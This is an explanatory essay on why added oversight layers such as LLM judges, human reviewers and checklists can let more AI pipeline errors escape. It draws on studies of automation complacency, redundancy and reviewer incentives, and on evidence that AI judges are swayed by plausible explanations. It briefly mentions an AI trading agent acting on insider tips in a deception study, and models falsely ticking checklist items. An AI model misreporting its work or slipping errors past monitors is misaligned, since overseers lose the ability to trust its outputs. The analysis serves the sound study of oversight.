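# When added oversight structure makes AI pipeline failures harder to see

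## Error rate, detection rate and escaped errors

Organisations that use AI for serious work usually run it in a pipeline, a sequence of steps by models, tools or people that turns a request into a delivered output. A step that exists only to catch or prevent mistakes is an oversight layer. It can be a person who reads the draft, a test, a checklist, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that grades or approves a model's output. LLM judges are now routine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes "Let AI check AI" as a common safeguard in code review, content moderation and compliance work, and attributes this to generative systems producing work far faster than people can check it.

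An added oversight layer normally catches some errors. It can also change how thoroughly the other layers check, or what an error looks like by the time someone sees it, so that fewer errors are reported while just as many wrong outputs reach the user. Reported errors also fall when errors really have become rarer, and telling the two cases apart takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

Suppose an AI drafts a firm's client reports, an LLM judge reviews each draft, and a person signs it off. The error rate, e, is the share of drafts that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong drafts that the checks flag. The share of all drafts with visible errors is therefore e·s. The share with escaped errors, which no check flags before the client uses the report, is e(1−s). A run with an escaped error is a silent failure if it raises no warning of any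 kind and so looks successful.

Here are three versions of the firm, each producing 10,000 drafts.

| Error rate (e) | Detection rate (s) | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| 10% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| 6% | 40% | 240 | 360 |

The drafts in the second row are no better than those in the first, but the error log is a third shorter and clients receive 50% more wrong reports. The third row has the shortest log and the fewest escaped errors, although its checks are as weak as those in the second. A system with a lower detection rate can therefore be safer, provided its error rate has fallen far enough. If detection drops to 40% from its level in the first row, the error rate must fall below about 6.7% for fewer errors to escape.

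A firm cannot tell from the log alone which row it is in. Four hundred logged errors are consistent with a 4% error rate and perfect detection, in which case no errors escape, but also with a 20% error rate and a 20% detection rate, in which case 1,600 escape. To find the number of escaped errors, the firm needs a second measurement from outside the log.

### Adding a layer in front of a person

Suppose the firm started without the judge. The person alone caught a share h of the wrong drafts, so e(1−h) escaped. Now the firm puts the judge in front, and the judge catches a share L of the errors. The person sees only what is left, and catches a share h′ of that. The escapes become e(1−L)(1−h′), and the judge has reduced them only if

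(1−L)(1−h′) < 1−h, which rearranges to h′ > 1 − (1−h)/(1−L).

With h at 60% and L at 50%, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%. Out of 1,000 wrong drafts, the person alone missed 400. The judge now removes 500, and if the person still catches 60% of the other 500, only 200 escape. If the person catches 40%, 300 escape. At 20%, 400 escape, the same as without the judge. At 10%, 450 escape, 50 more than without the judge.

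That example leaves a lot of slack. Other values leave much less.

| Person alone catches (h) | Judge catches (L) | Person must still catch more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% | 56% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% |

If a judge is at least as good at catching errors as the human reviewer, adding it cannot make matters worse in this way, even if the reviewer then approves everything unread. A weak check placed before a careful reviewer backfires most easily.

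There are two obvious reasons for h′ to be lower than h. One is automation complacency, where people check less once they come to rely on an automated system. The other is correlated misses. If the judge and the person tend to find the same errors, the judge has already caught errors the person would have found, so the person catches a smaller share of the remaining errors even when reading as carefully as before.

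Overlap between the judge and the person can make the new layer useless, but it cannot by itself increase the number of escaped errors. In the most extreme case, all 500 errors the judge catches are among the 600 the person would have caught. The person then finds the other 100 of the remaining 500, which is 20%, exactly the break-even rate. With complete overlap the two rates are always equal, because (h−L)/(1−L) and 1 − (1−h)/(1−L) are the same quantity. Escapes increase only if the person misses errors they would previously have caught, either because they read less closely or because the errors have become harder to see.

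The calculation also assumes that e stays constant. If whoever is responsible for the drafts takes less care because a judge will check them anyway, e rises. With L at 50% and h′ at 40%, 30% of errors escape instead of 40%, so a one-third rise in e would cancel the gain.

### Ability and threshold

A person who catches fewer wrong drafts may have become worse at telling wrong from right. Or they may have become readier to approve things in general. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It needs two rates: H, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F, the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

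d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = ½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The first quantity, d′, is discriminability, or how far apart wrong and right outputs look to the reviewer. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold. When c is zero, the reviewer passes wrong outputs as often as they reject right ones. A lower c means the reviewer accepts outputs more readily.

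Papers define the sign of c differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) uses the textbook formula, with a minus sign in front of the half. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, reach the version used here by treating a right answer as the signal and acceptance as the "yes". Their hit rate is therefore 1−F and their false-alarm rate 1−H, and because z(1−p) equals −z(p), the minus signs cancel. Chen and colleagues count rejection as the "yes", so in their results a more negative c means a greater readiness to reject, the opposite of what it means here.

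Why bother with two numbers when accuracy is one? Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, adds together the wrong outputs rejected and the right outputs accepted. When a reviewer's threshold drops, they accept more of everything. They do better on the right outputs and worse on the wrong ones, and since right outputs usually outnumber wrong ones, the improvement can swamp the loss. Suppose that a reviewer of 10,000 drafts, a tenth of them wrong, keeps the same d′ while c falls by 0.4:

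| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts rejected (H) | 60% | 44% |
| Right drafts rejected (F) | 10% | 4.6% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.51 | −0.91 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Escaped errors | 400 | 558 |

Accuracy has gone up three points, but 158 more wrong reports have gone out, so a firm that scored its reviewers by accuracy would mistake this for an improvement.

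Something close to this happens with real judges. Cai and colleagues gave 14 AI judges the same images, questions and candidate answers, with and without a plausible explanation attached to the answer. Without explanations, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers. With them, they rejected between 28.6% and 29.9%, depending on the kind of explanation. They also wrongly rejected fewer right answers, about 12% instead of 23.3%, so accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. The acceptance threshold dropped by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear average change in discriminability. One judge, Google's Gemma 3-27B, became 1.7 to 6.7 points more accurate even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

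Slightly more than half of the candidate answers in that comparison were wrong, far more than most working pipelines would tolerate, and accuracy depends on that share. If only a tenth of the answers were wrong and the average rejection rates stayed the same, attaching step-by-step explanations would raise accuracy from about 73% to about 82%, even though the judges would miss more of the errors.

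### Defence in depth and its critics

Engineers and psychologists studying industrial accidents met this problem long before language models existed. They started from defence in depth, the practice of giving a hazardous plant many protective functions, barriers and standby machines so that a single fault can cause an accident only if others coincide with it. Jonathan Bendor illustrates the strong case for this practice with a car that has separate brake circuits, an example reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. Critics accept this arithmetic, but they doubt that the circuits are as independent as they look and ask whether people drive differently once they know about the second one.

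In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, a paper for a 1989 conference in Tokyo, Rasmussen observed that a well-defended plant often shows no response to a single fault. People are extremely reliable when their slips have immediate, visible effects that they can correct, and he gave the example of driving through Paris in the rush hour. A maintenance worker who leaves a backup out of action sees no such effect, because the rest of the plant compensates. The fault remains while others accumulate, and the longer each one lasts, the more likely several are to coincide. Rasmussen concluded that shortening the time these hidden errors last would improve safety more than making them less frequent.

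Suppose two independent backups each break about once in ten years and stay broken, unnoticed, for a year. Each is out of action roughly a tenth of the time, and both are out together about 1% of the time. If inspectors find every fault within a month, the figure for both drops to about 0.007%. In this simple model, halving how often faults occur helps exactly as much as halving how long they last, so Rasmussen's preference for the second rests instead on his view of organisations. He thought that firms and workers keep altering their procedures to save effort and money, and that nobody can or should stop them, so errors will keep arriving and improvement has to come from recovering from them.

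Rasmussen later observed, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), that when a plant has several overlapping defences, breaching one has no immediate visible effect. Cost pressure is constant and nothing counteracts it, so the defences tend to degenerate over time. One of his cases was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Separate departments handled cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and docking, and people in each economised without being able to see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. The person who signs off reports in the running example could end up in a similar position. If they skim, the judge still catches much of what they would have caught, few clients complain, and skimming appears to do no harm.

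In the 1989 paper, Rasmussen called defence in depth a fallacy "unless special management precautions are taken", by which he meant indicators that show decision makers how much margin they have left. He was not arguing that the defences should be removed.

A year later, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave a second version of the argument in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990). He distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by pilots, drivers or control-room staff that do harm at once, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions by designers, managers or maintenance crews that do harm only when some local event triggers it. His evidence included an industry analysis of 180 significant event reports from nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated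 only about 8% of them. This is good reason to look for causes that precede the operators' actions, but the analysis did not measure how far the safeguards had concealed the other 92%.

Reason made a more general claim about concealment, that elaborate defences make a system "opaque to those who control it". He also noticed that managers faced with a bad safety record often blame careless operators, then support that position by listing all the safety devices they have installed. Although the list is accurate, it stops them from looking for the cause.

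Reason also gave the case against his own worry. He wrote that engineered safety measures had left many dangerous technologies largely protected against single failures, which he called "an enormous engineering achievement". A simpler system with fewer defences would need fewer hidden faults to produce an accident. He acknowledged that his comparison of latent failures to germs resident in a body was far from a workable theory, and that it would be of little value if people could identify the germs only after a disaster. He ended with organisations that run many layers of people at very low error rates, including air traffic control and two US Navy aircraft carriers. In air traffic control, extra observers help as intended. When one controller has too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gather round without being asked, watch for danger points, and point to them.

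The most direct criticism of adding more checkers came from the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He described three ways redundancy, the use of several units where one would do, can go wrong.

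The first is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every unit at once. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan considers how many engines an airliner should have, assuming that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing and the aircraft can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two and about 1.2% with three. Three engines are riskier than one because the third adds another possible source of fire and barely raises the chance of keeping one engine running. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. The break-even formula for the report-writing firm has no term for this danger, but it would need one if the judge could also edit the drafts, because its edits could make a correct report wrong.

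Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking. Unlike machines, people know when they have backups, and they may slacken because they expect someone else to catch what they miss, so h′ falls. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected, so e rises.

Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each critical rocket joint had two rubber seals. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had raised doubts about the seals, and on the night before the launch, four of the company's senior managers at first supported a postponement because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold stiffened both. Sagan's interpretation is one of several. The official inquiry emphasized political pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasized an engineering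 culture that had come to treat the risk as normal.

Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these effects can occur and asked how large they are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, calculated the effect of shirking. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, three do slightly worse, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Total effectiveness then rises well above Sagan's peak and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn thought his version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't believe that adding guards stops helping after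 the first few.

Adding people can also make each person more effective. Some guards at American plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a larger force to stand and fight. A larger force can also pair people up, so that no traitor is ever alone with the means to cause a catastrophe. He also gave reasons on the other side, such as tired guards on longer shifts and hurried background checks. He concluded that Sagan had given a warning, and that nobody had public data on the shape of the curve.

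Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He used the service record of airliner engines to distinguish failures in which one unit brings down another from failures in which an outside cause hits both. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors, modelled as infiltrators among the guards, made security worse as the force grew. Shirking wasted guards and aggravated the infiltration problem. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to one. Ghaffarzadegan lacked real data and had to devise the equations, so the simulation shows that Sagan's account is internally consistent but gives little evidence of how often these effects occur in practice.

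The disagreement is therefore about how often one cause defeats several layers and how much each layer's performance drops when another is added. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* addresses the first quantity by calculating what level of redundancy is still worth having at a given prevalence of shared failures. Bunn proposed measuring the second through exercises that American nuclear sites already ran, in which mock attackers tried to break in. He suggested using them to record how guard forces of different sizes performed, but recognized that guards know when an exercise is under way and are likely to shirk less as a result.

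## How people review work that has already been checked

How much an extra check helps depends on how often the person reviewing after it still catches the errors it missed. Psychologists have measured this by giving two groups the same errors to find, with one group working alone and the other working with a machine that has missed those errors.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards, split into four blocks with 24 defects each. Every picture started out blurred, and students used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other believed that an industrial robot had already inspected the boards and saw its red marks around the defects. The marks were perfect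 for the first three blocks, but in the fourth, five defects had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and those who saw the marks found 3.3.

The detection rate on these defects fell from about 85% to 66%. The robot was still well worth having. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or 19 of the 96. The robot marked 91, and at a 66% detection rate a student would find about 3.3 of the other five, missing fewer than two. At the same two detection rates, a student with the robot would miss more than a student alone only if the robot caught less than about 55% of defects.

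However, people might not put in less effort when they check after a robot that poor. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier experiments in which people did not reduce their effort when their partner was moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder to make up for a bad one. A weak first check is therefore most dangerous when reviewers overestimate it.

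Watching the students work would not have revealed the problem in the circuit-board experiment. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and spent the same time on it, about 19 seconds at first and 11 by the end. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept up the physical routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence for the effect is fairly thin. It comes from 42 students and five defects, and the test result (Z = −1.83) meets the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers predicted the direction in advance.

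In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a much larger effect. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never would.

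Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (97% detected), while students with it missed 2.44 (59% detected). Skitka's own discussion gives 65% for students with the aid, which does not match that average. These students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. They still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events it got right. Someone who checked only the total would therefore have seen an improvement and missed the new kind of error.

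### Why the second look is weaker

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in a hundred approved drafts has good reason to think the next one is fine. A programmer reading code that has already passed its tests is in a similar position. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved over time.

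People can rely too much on a machine without believing it is infallible. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore do little if they are already sceptical but put little effort into checking.

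A good first check also makes the remaining errors rare. If 10% of a firm's drafts are wrong, a reviewer who sees every draft meets a wrong one about once in every 10. If a judge first removes half of the wrong drafts, that becomes one in 19, and if it removes 95% of them, about one in 180. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to watch for occasional failures. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching well for much more than half an hour when very little happens.

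In the circuit-board experiment, the drop in detection could come from the rarity of unmarked defects as much as from relying on the robot. The students checking the robot's work had gone through 240 pictures without an unmarked defect before it first missed one, while the students working alone had been finding defects throughout. The experiment's design cannot separate the two causes, which usually occur together in a working pipeline.

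Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. It is partly sensible, because attention is limited and people should spend it where they expect problems, but they can then miss failures in places they have stopped checking. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They did not seem to use the freed attention elsewhere, since their joystick tracking was no better.

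Adding a second checker does not necessarily help, because people may slacken in the way Sagan described. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker was almost faultless, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

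*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports an experiment that tested crews of two directly. Forty-eight pairs and 48 individuals flew the simulator with the fallible aid. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls and the co-pilot helped to watch while working through multiplication problems. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference.

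Someone watching alone at that rate misses about 31% of the events. Two people watching independently would both miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews on each side, a drop from 31% to 10% should have been easy to detect, so the null result means the second watcher fell well short of an independent check. The study could still have missed a smaller benefit.

In the same experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Teaching them about the two typical errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

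### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

People overseeing AI often start from a model's answer, which can bias them towards agreeing with it, an effect called anchoring. To study how AI help affects human judgement, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, others asked whether a household robot should refuse a task, and the rest tested factual or cultural knowledge. Three people answered each question without help, three with one form of help and three with another, and the researchers took the most common answer in each group.

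In the first form, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The interface showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, to discourage people from deferring to the answer it rated highest. In the second form, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

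Overall accuracy doesn't show most of what happened, so the researchers split it into two rates. q0 is people's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong, and q1 is their accuracy on the questions it gets right. If the AI's answer is the work under review, q0 measures how often people would correct its mistakes. Overall accuracy is the average of q0 and q1, weighted by how often the model is wrong and right.

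| Form of help | Accuracy on all questions | Model wrong (q0) | Model right (q1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | about 76% → 84% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | about 78% → 89% |

With the candidate answers, accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Sonnet got roughly 1,370 questions wrong. People without help answered about 500 of those correctly, compared with only about 280 for people shown the candidate answers. The second form of help looks like a modest success judged by the first column alone, but people who had it also corrected about 200 fewer mistakes than people without help.

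The same weighted average explains why overall accuracy fell with Sonnet's help and rose with Gemini's. Sonnet's help raised accuracy by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right and lowered it by 16.1 points on those it got wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only if Sonnet were wrong on fewer than about 31% of questions. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. Gemini's break-even error rate was about 44%, and it was wrong on 36.6%. If the researchers had used easier questions, on which Sonnet was wrong only 10% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by about five points, even though people would have been just as bad at catching Sonnet's errors.

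Hiding the model's ranking did little to protect people from its mistakes. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate on the list was right. People who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11% of the time on the deception questions, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The lists had at most three candidates, so picking at random would have done better. The rationales may have contributed, or the wrong answers may just have been more plausible.

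In one deception question, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager about the tips and said it had taken them into account. The reference answer was that the message was not deceptive. All three people who answered without help agreed, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the message deceptive, though with less confidence on average. They apparently had doubts but went along with the model.

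With Gemini's subtasks, people often had little left to do. On the cultural-knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open. In another example, each subtask restated Gemini's preference for one of two replies. People with these subtasks took up to 347 seconds, compared with at most 80 for unaided people, but all three still chose the reply Gemini preferred.

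When asked about detailed plans for a household robot, people rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of help. With help, they also correctly accepted more of the safe plans. This looks like a lower threshold for accepting plans, similar to the one Cai and colleagues found in AI judges.

Shi and colleagues call these "observational condition comparisons", not causal effects. They collected the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also used the model's standalone answer to decide whether the model was wrong, and that was not always the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. Still, q0 fell and q1 rose with both forms of help, as one would expect if people were following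 the model. A general difference in skill between the groups would tend to move both in the same direction.

A popular remedy for anchoring, known as cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to their own view before they see the machine's. Shi and colleagues list it among the ideas worth testing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions*, a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* (November 2026), tested it with disappointing results. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. In the last block, physicians who formed a view first were right 52% of the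 time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Every AI answer in that last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means the physicians overruled the AI more often than not. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which presumably made the task harder even for someone ignoring the AI. Neely mentions no group that worked without the AI, so the fall in accuracy does not measure reliance alone. Neely also notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do. Cognitive forcing did not help here, but a study of 48 people is too small to show that it is generally harmful.

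### The cost of paying for attention

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, add an economic explanation to the psychological ones above. It would apply even to a perfectly attentive and rational reviewer. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, more reliable AI makes careful oversight more expensive to motivate, because reviewers must spend effort on outputs that are almost always right.

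Suppose a firm pays a reviewer an amount R for each report that turns out to be correct. A share p of the reports that reach them is wrong. Reading one carefully costs the reviewer effort worth k, and catches a share h of the errors. Careful reading raises the chance of a correct report by p·h, so it is worth the reviewer's while only if

R·p·h > k, or R > k/(p·h).

If k is $1 and h is 80%, the firm must pay more than $12.50 per correct report when 10% of items are wrong. The threshold rises to $125 when 1% are wrong and $1,250 when 0.1% are wrong. If the firm pays less, the reviewer does better to approve everything. A judge that removes half of the errors before the reviewer sees them doubles the required pay.

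Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. For payments that depend linearly on accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks do not change this, because a randomly chosen report is also unlikely to contain an error. For more complicated schemes, such as bonuses for reaching a target, they prove that the payment must still grow without limit, but their lower bound rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from one in ten to one in a thousand, 1/p becomes a hundred times larger but its logarithm only triples. Their result therefore does not rule out accuracy-based schemes that cost far less than linear ones.

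Their solution is to plant known errors in the work and pay a bonus for catching them. If the firm plants an error in 5% of reports, the reviewer in the example will read carefully for any bonus above $25, however rare natural errors become. The reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors, so the firm pays the bonus on 4% of reports, or about $1 per report. This works for natural errors too only if the reviewer can't tell which reports contain planted ones.

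Wharton lists other ways a rational firm might respond, including using no human reviewer and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The firm might also prefer an AI with predictable weaknesses, so that reviewers know where to look.

Incentives may explain only part of the problem. The model assumes that people weigh effort against pay and know how often the AI errs. Skitka's students received course credit and no bonus for accuracy, yet those without the aid caught 97% of the six events. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot searched for just as long as those without it, and thought they were doing a good job. If lapses like theirs are involuntary, better pay may help less than the model predicts. The model fits best where people knowingly skim, as the second inspectors did with the chemical products.

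### When assistance helps

The most encouraging experiment comes from debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

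They then built an assistant that uses a language model to assess each requirement, and tested it on 66 law students, whom they randomly assigned to work with or without it. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They rejected more of the defective cases in all three categories of defect:

| Type of defect | Defective cases rejected | Sound cases accepted |
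| --- | --- | --- |
| Should prevent judgment (11 cases) | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
| Should reduce the amount (18 cases) | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
| Plaintiff could amend (44 cases) | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

In the first and third categories, the students rejected more bad cases and accepted more good ones. A shift in the acceptance threshold cannot produce both changes. In the first category, discriminability (d′) rose from about 1.5 to 2.3, but the students rejected only one more of the 11 defective cases.

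The time limit may have made the assistant look more helpful than it was. Students had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Working faster could therefore improve detection even without better judgement.

These students over-relied on the AI too. Worledge and colleagues found that where the assistant was wrong, students using it corrected most of its mistakes, but tended to get slightly fewer requirements right than unaided students did. Shi and colleagues found the same fall in q0, but a larger one. In Worledge and colleagues' study, gains elsewhere outweighed the fall because the assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, with accuracy between 87% and 98%. Shi and colleagues had chosen datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have something to contribute.

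The kind of help may also matter. For each recommendation, the court assistant quoted the relevant passages and linked them to the original documents, so students could check a date or a balance without searching through an average of 55 pages. The largest improvements were on requirements that involved this kind of search. Similarly, Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. But the court study had no group that received recommendations without citations, so it doesn't show how much the citations contributed.

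AI-assisted colonoscopies also reveal more polyps than conventional ones, according to an analysis of 43 clinical trials cited in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. A doctor can look straight at a spot the software highlights, much as the law students could look at a highlighted quotation. But doctors could find more polyps overall and still look less closely where the software highlights nothing, just as Skitka's students did better overall while missing more of the events the aid failed to flag.

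Such a result may or may not count as a success, depending on which layer is new. The court already had human reviewers and wanted to know whether adding AI would help them find more defects. For that purpose, total detection is the right measure, and catching slightly fewer of the assistant's mistakes is acceptable. A company that adds a person to supervise an AI wants to know how many of the AI's errors that person will catch, so it needs q0, which can fall while overall accuracy rises.

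Another option is to stop asking people to review everything. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Assisting people on those remaining cases added almost nothing. This policy depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of dividing cases between people and models. Even with the best rule for each picked afterwards, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using whichever source was better overall. On their safety and deception questions, several of these methods missed about 59% of the corrections people could have made, often because the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

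Duke Health's *Comment* reports a proposal by three researchers that effective human oversight in medicine requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. These seem like minimum requirements, because Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail, had accurate instruments in front of them, and were free to ignore its instructions, but still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

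## Checklists, test suites and the meaning of a pass

A checklist or test suite (a set of automated tests for software) covers only the faults that somebody thought to check for. But people often treat a pass as a verdict on all of the work, and then pay less attention to faults that were never checked.

Suppose the report-writing firm runs each draft through a checklist before it reaches the reviewer who signs off. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong. Sixty have a listed fault, such as a total that doesn't add up, and 40 have an unlisted one, such as advice that doesn't suit the client. If the checklist catches all 60, then 940 drafts pass and 40 of those are wrong. The chance that a draft reaching the reviewer is wrong has fallen from 10% to 4.3%, so the reviewer has good reason to relax a little. But the chance that it has an unlisted fault has risen slightly, from 4% to 4.3%.

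A sensible reviewer would stop checking the totals and look just as hard at the advice. If they relax about everything and catch 30% of unlisted faults instead of 60%, 28 of those faults escape instead of 16. The checklist still helps overall, because 40 wrong drafts would have escaped without it, but clients receive more bad advice than before.

In that example the checklist works perfectly on the faults it covers. Real passes can mean less, and it is useful to separate three ways this happens:

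- **Missing item:** nothing on the list covers the fault.
- **False tick:** a person or model marks an item as done when nobody did it, or as met when it isn't.
- **Empty check:** the check runs, but it would pass even with the fault present.

A longer checklist solves only the problem of missing checks. Catching items that were ticked but never done requires evidence of the work. To find checks that pass even when the system is broken, someone can break it on purpose and see which checks still pass.

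### Surgical checklists

The best measurements of what a checklist does when people use it come from surgery. World Health Organization guidelines for safer operations led to a 19-item checklist, and Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after hospitals introduced it. *Surgical checklists*, an article on the human side of the procedure, reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%.

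Later results varied widely. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison in Ontario hospitals. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths there fell by 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. It also cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3%, and an Italian one in which deaths within 90 days fell by 27% but there was no difference in deaths within 30 days.

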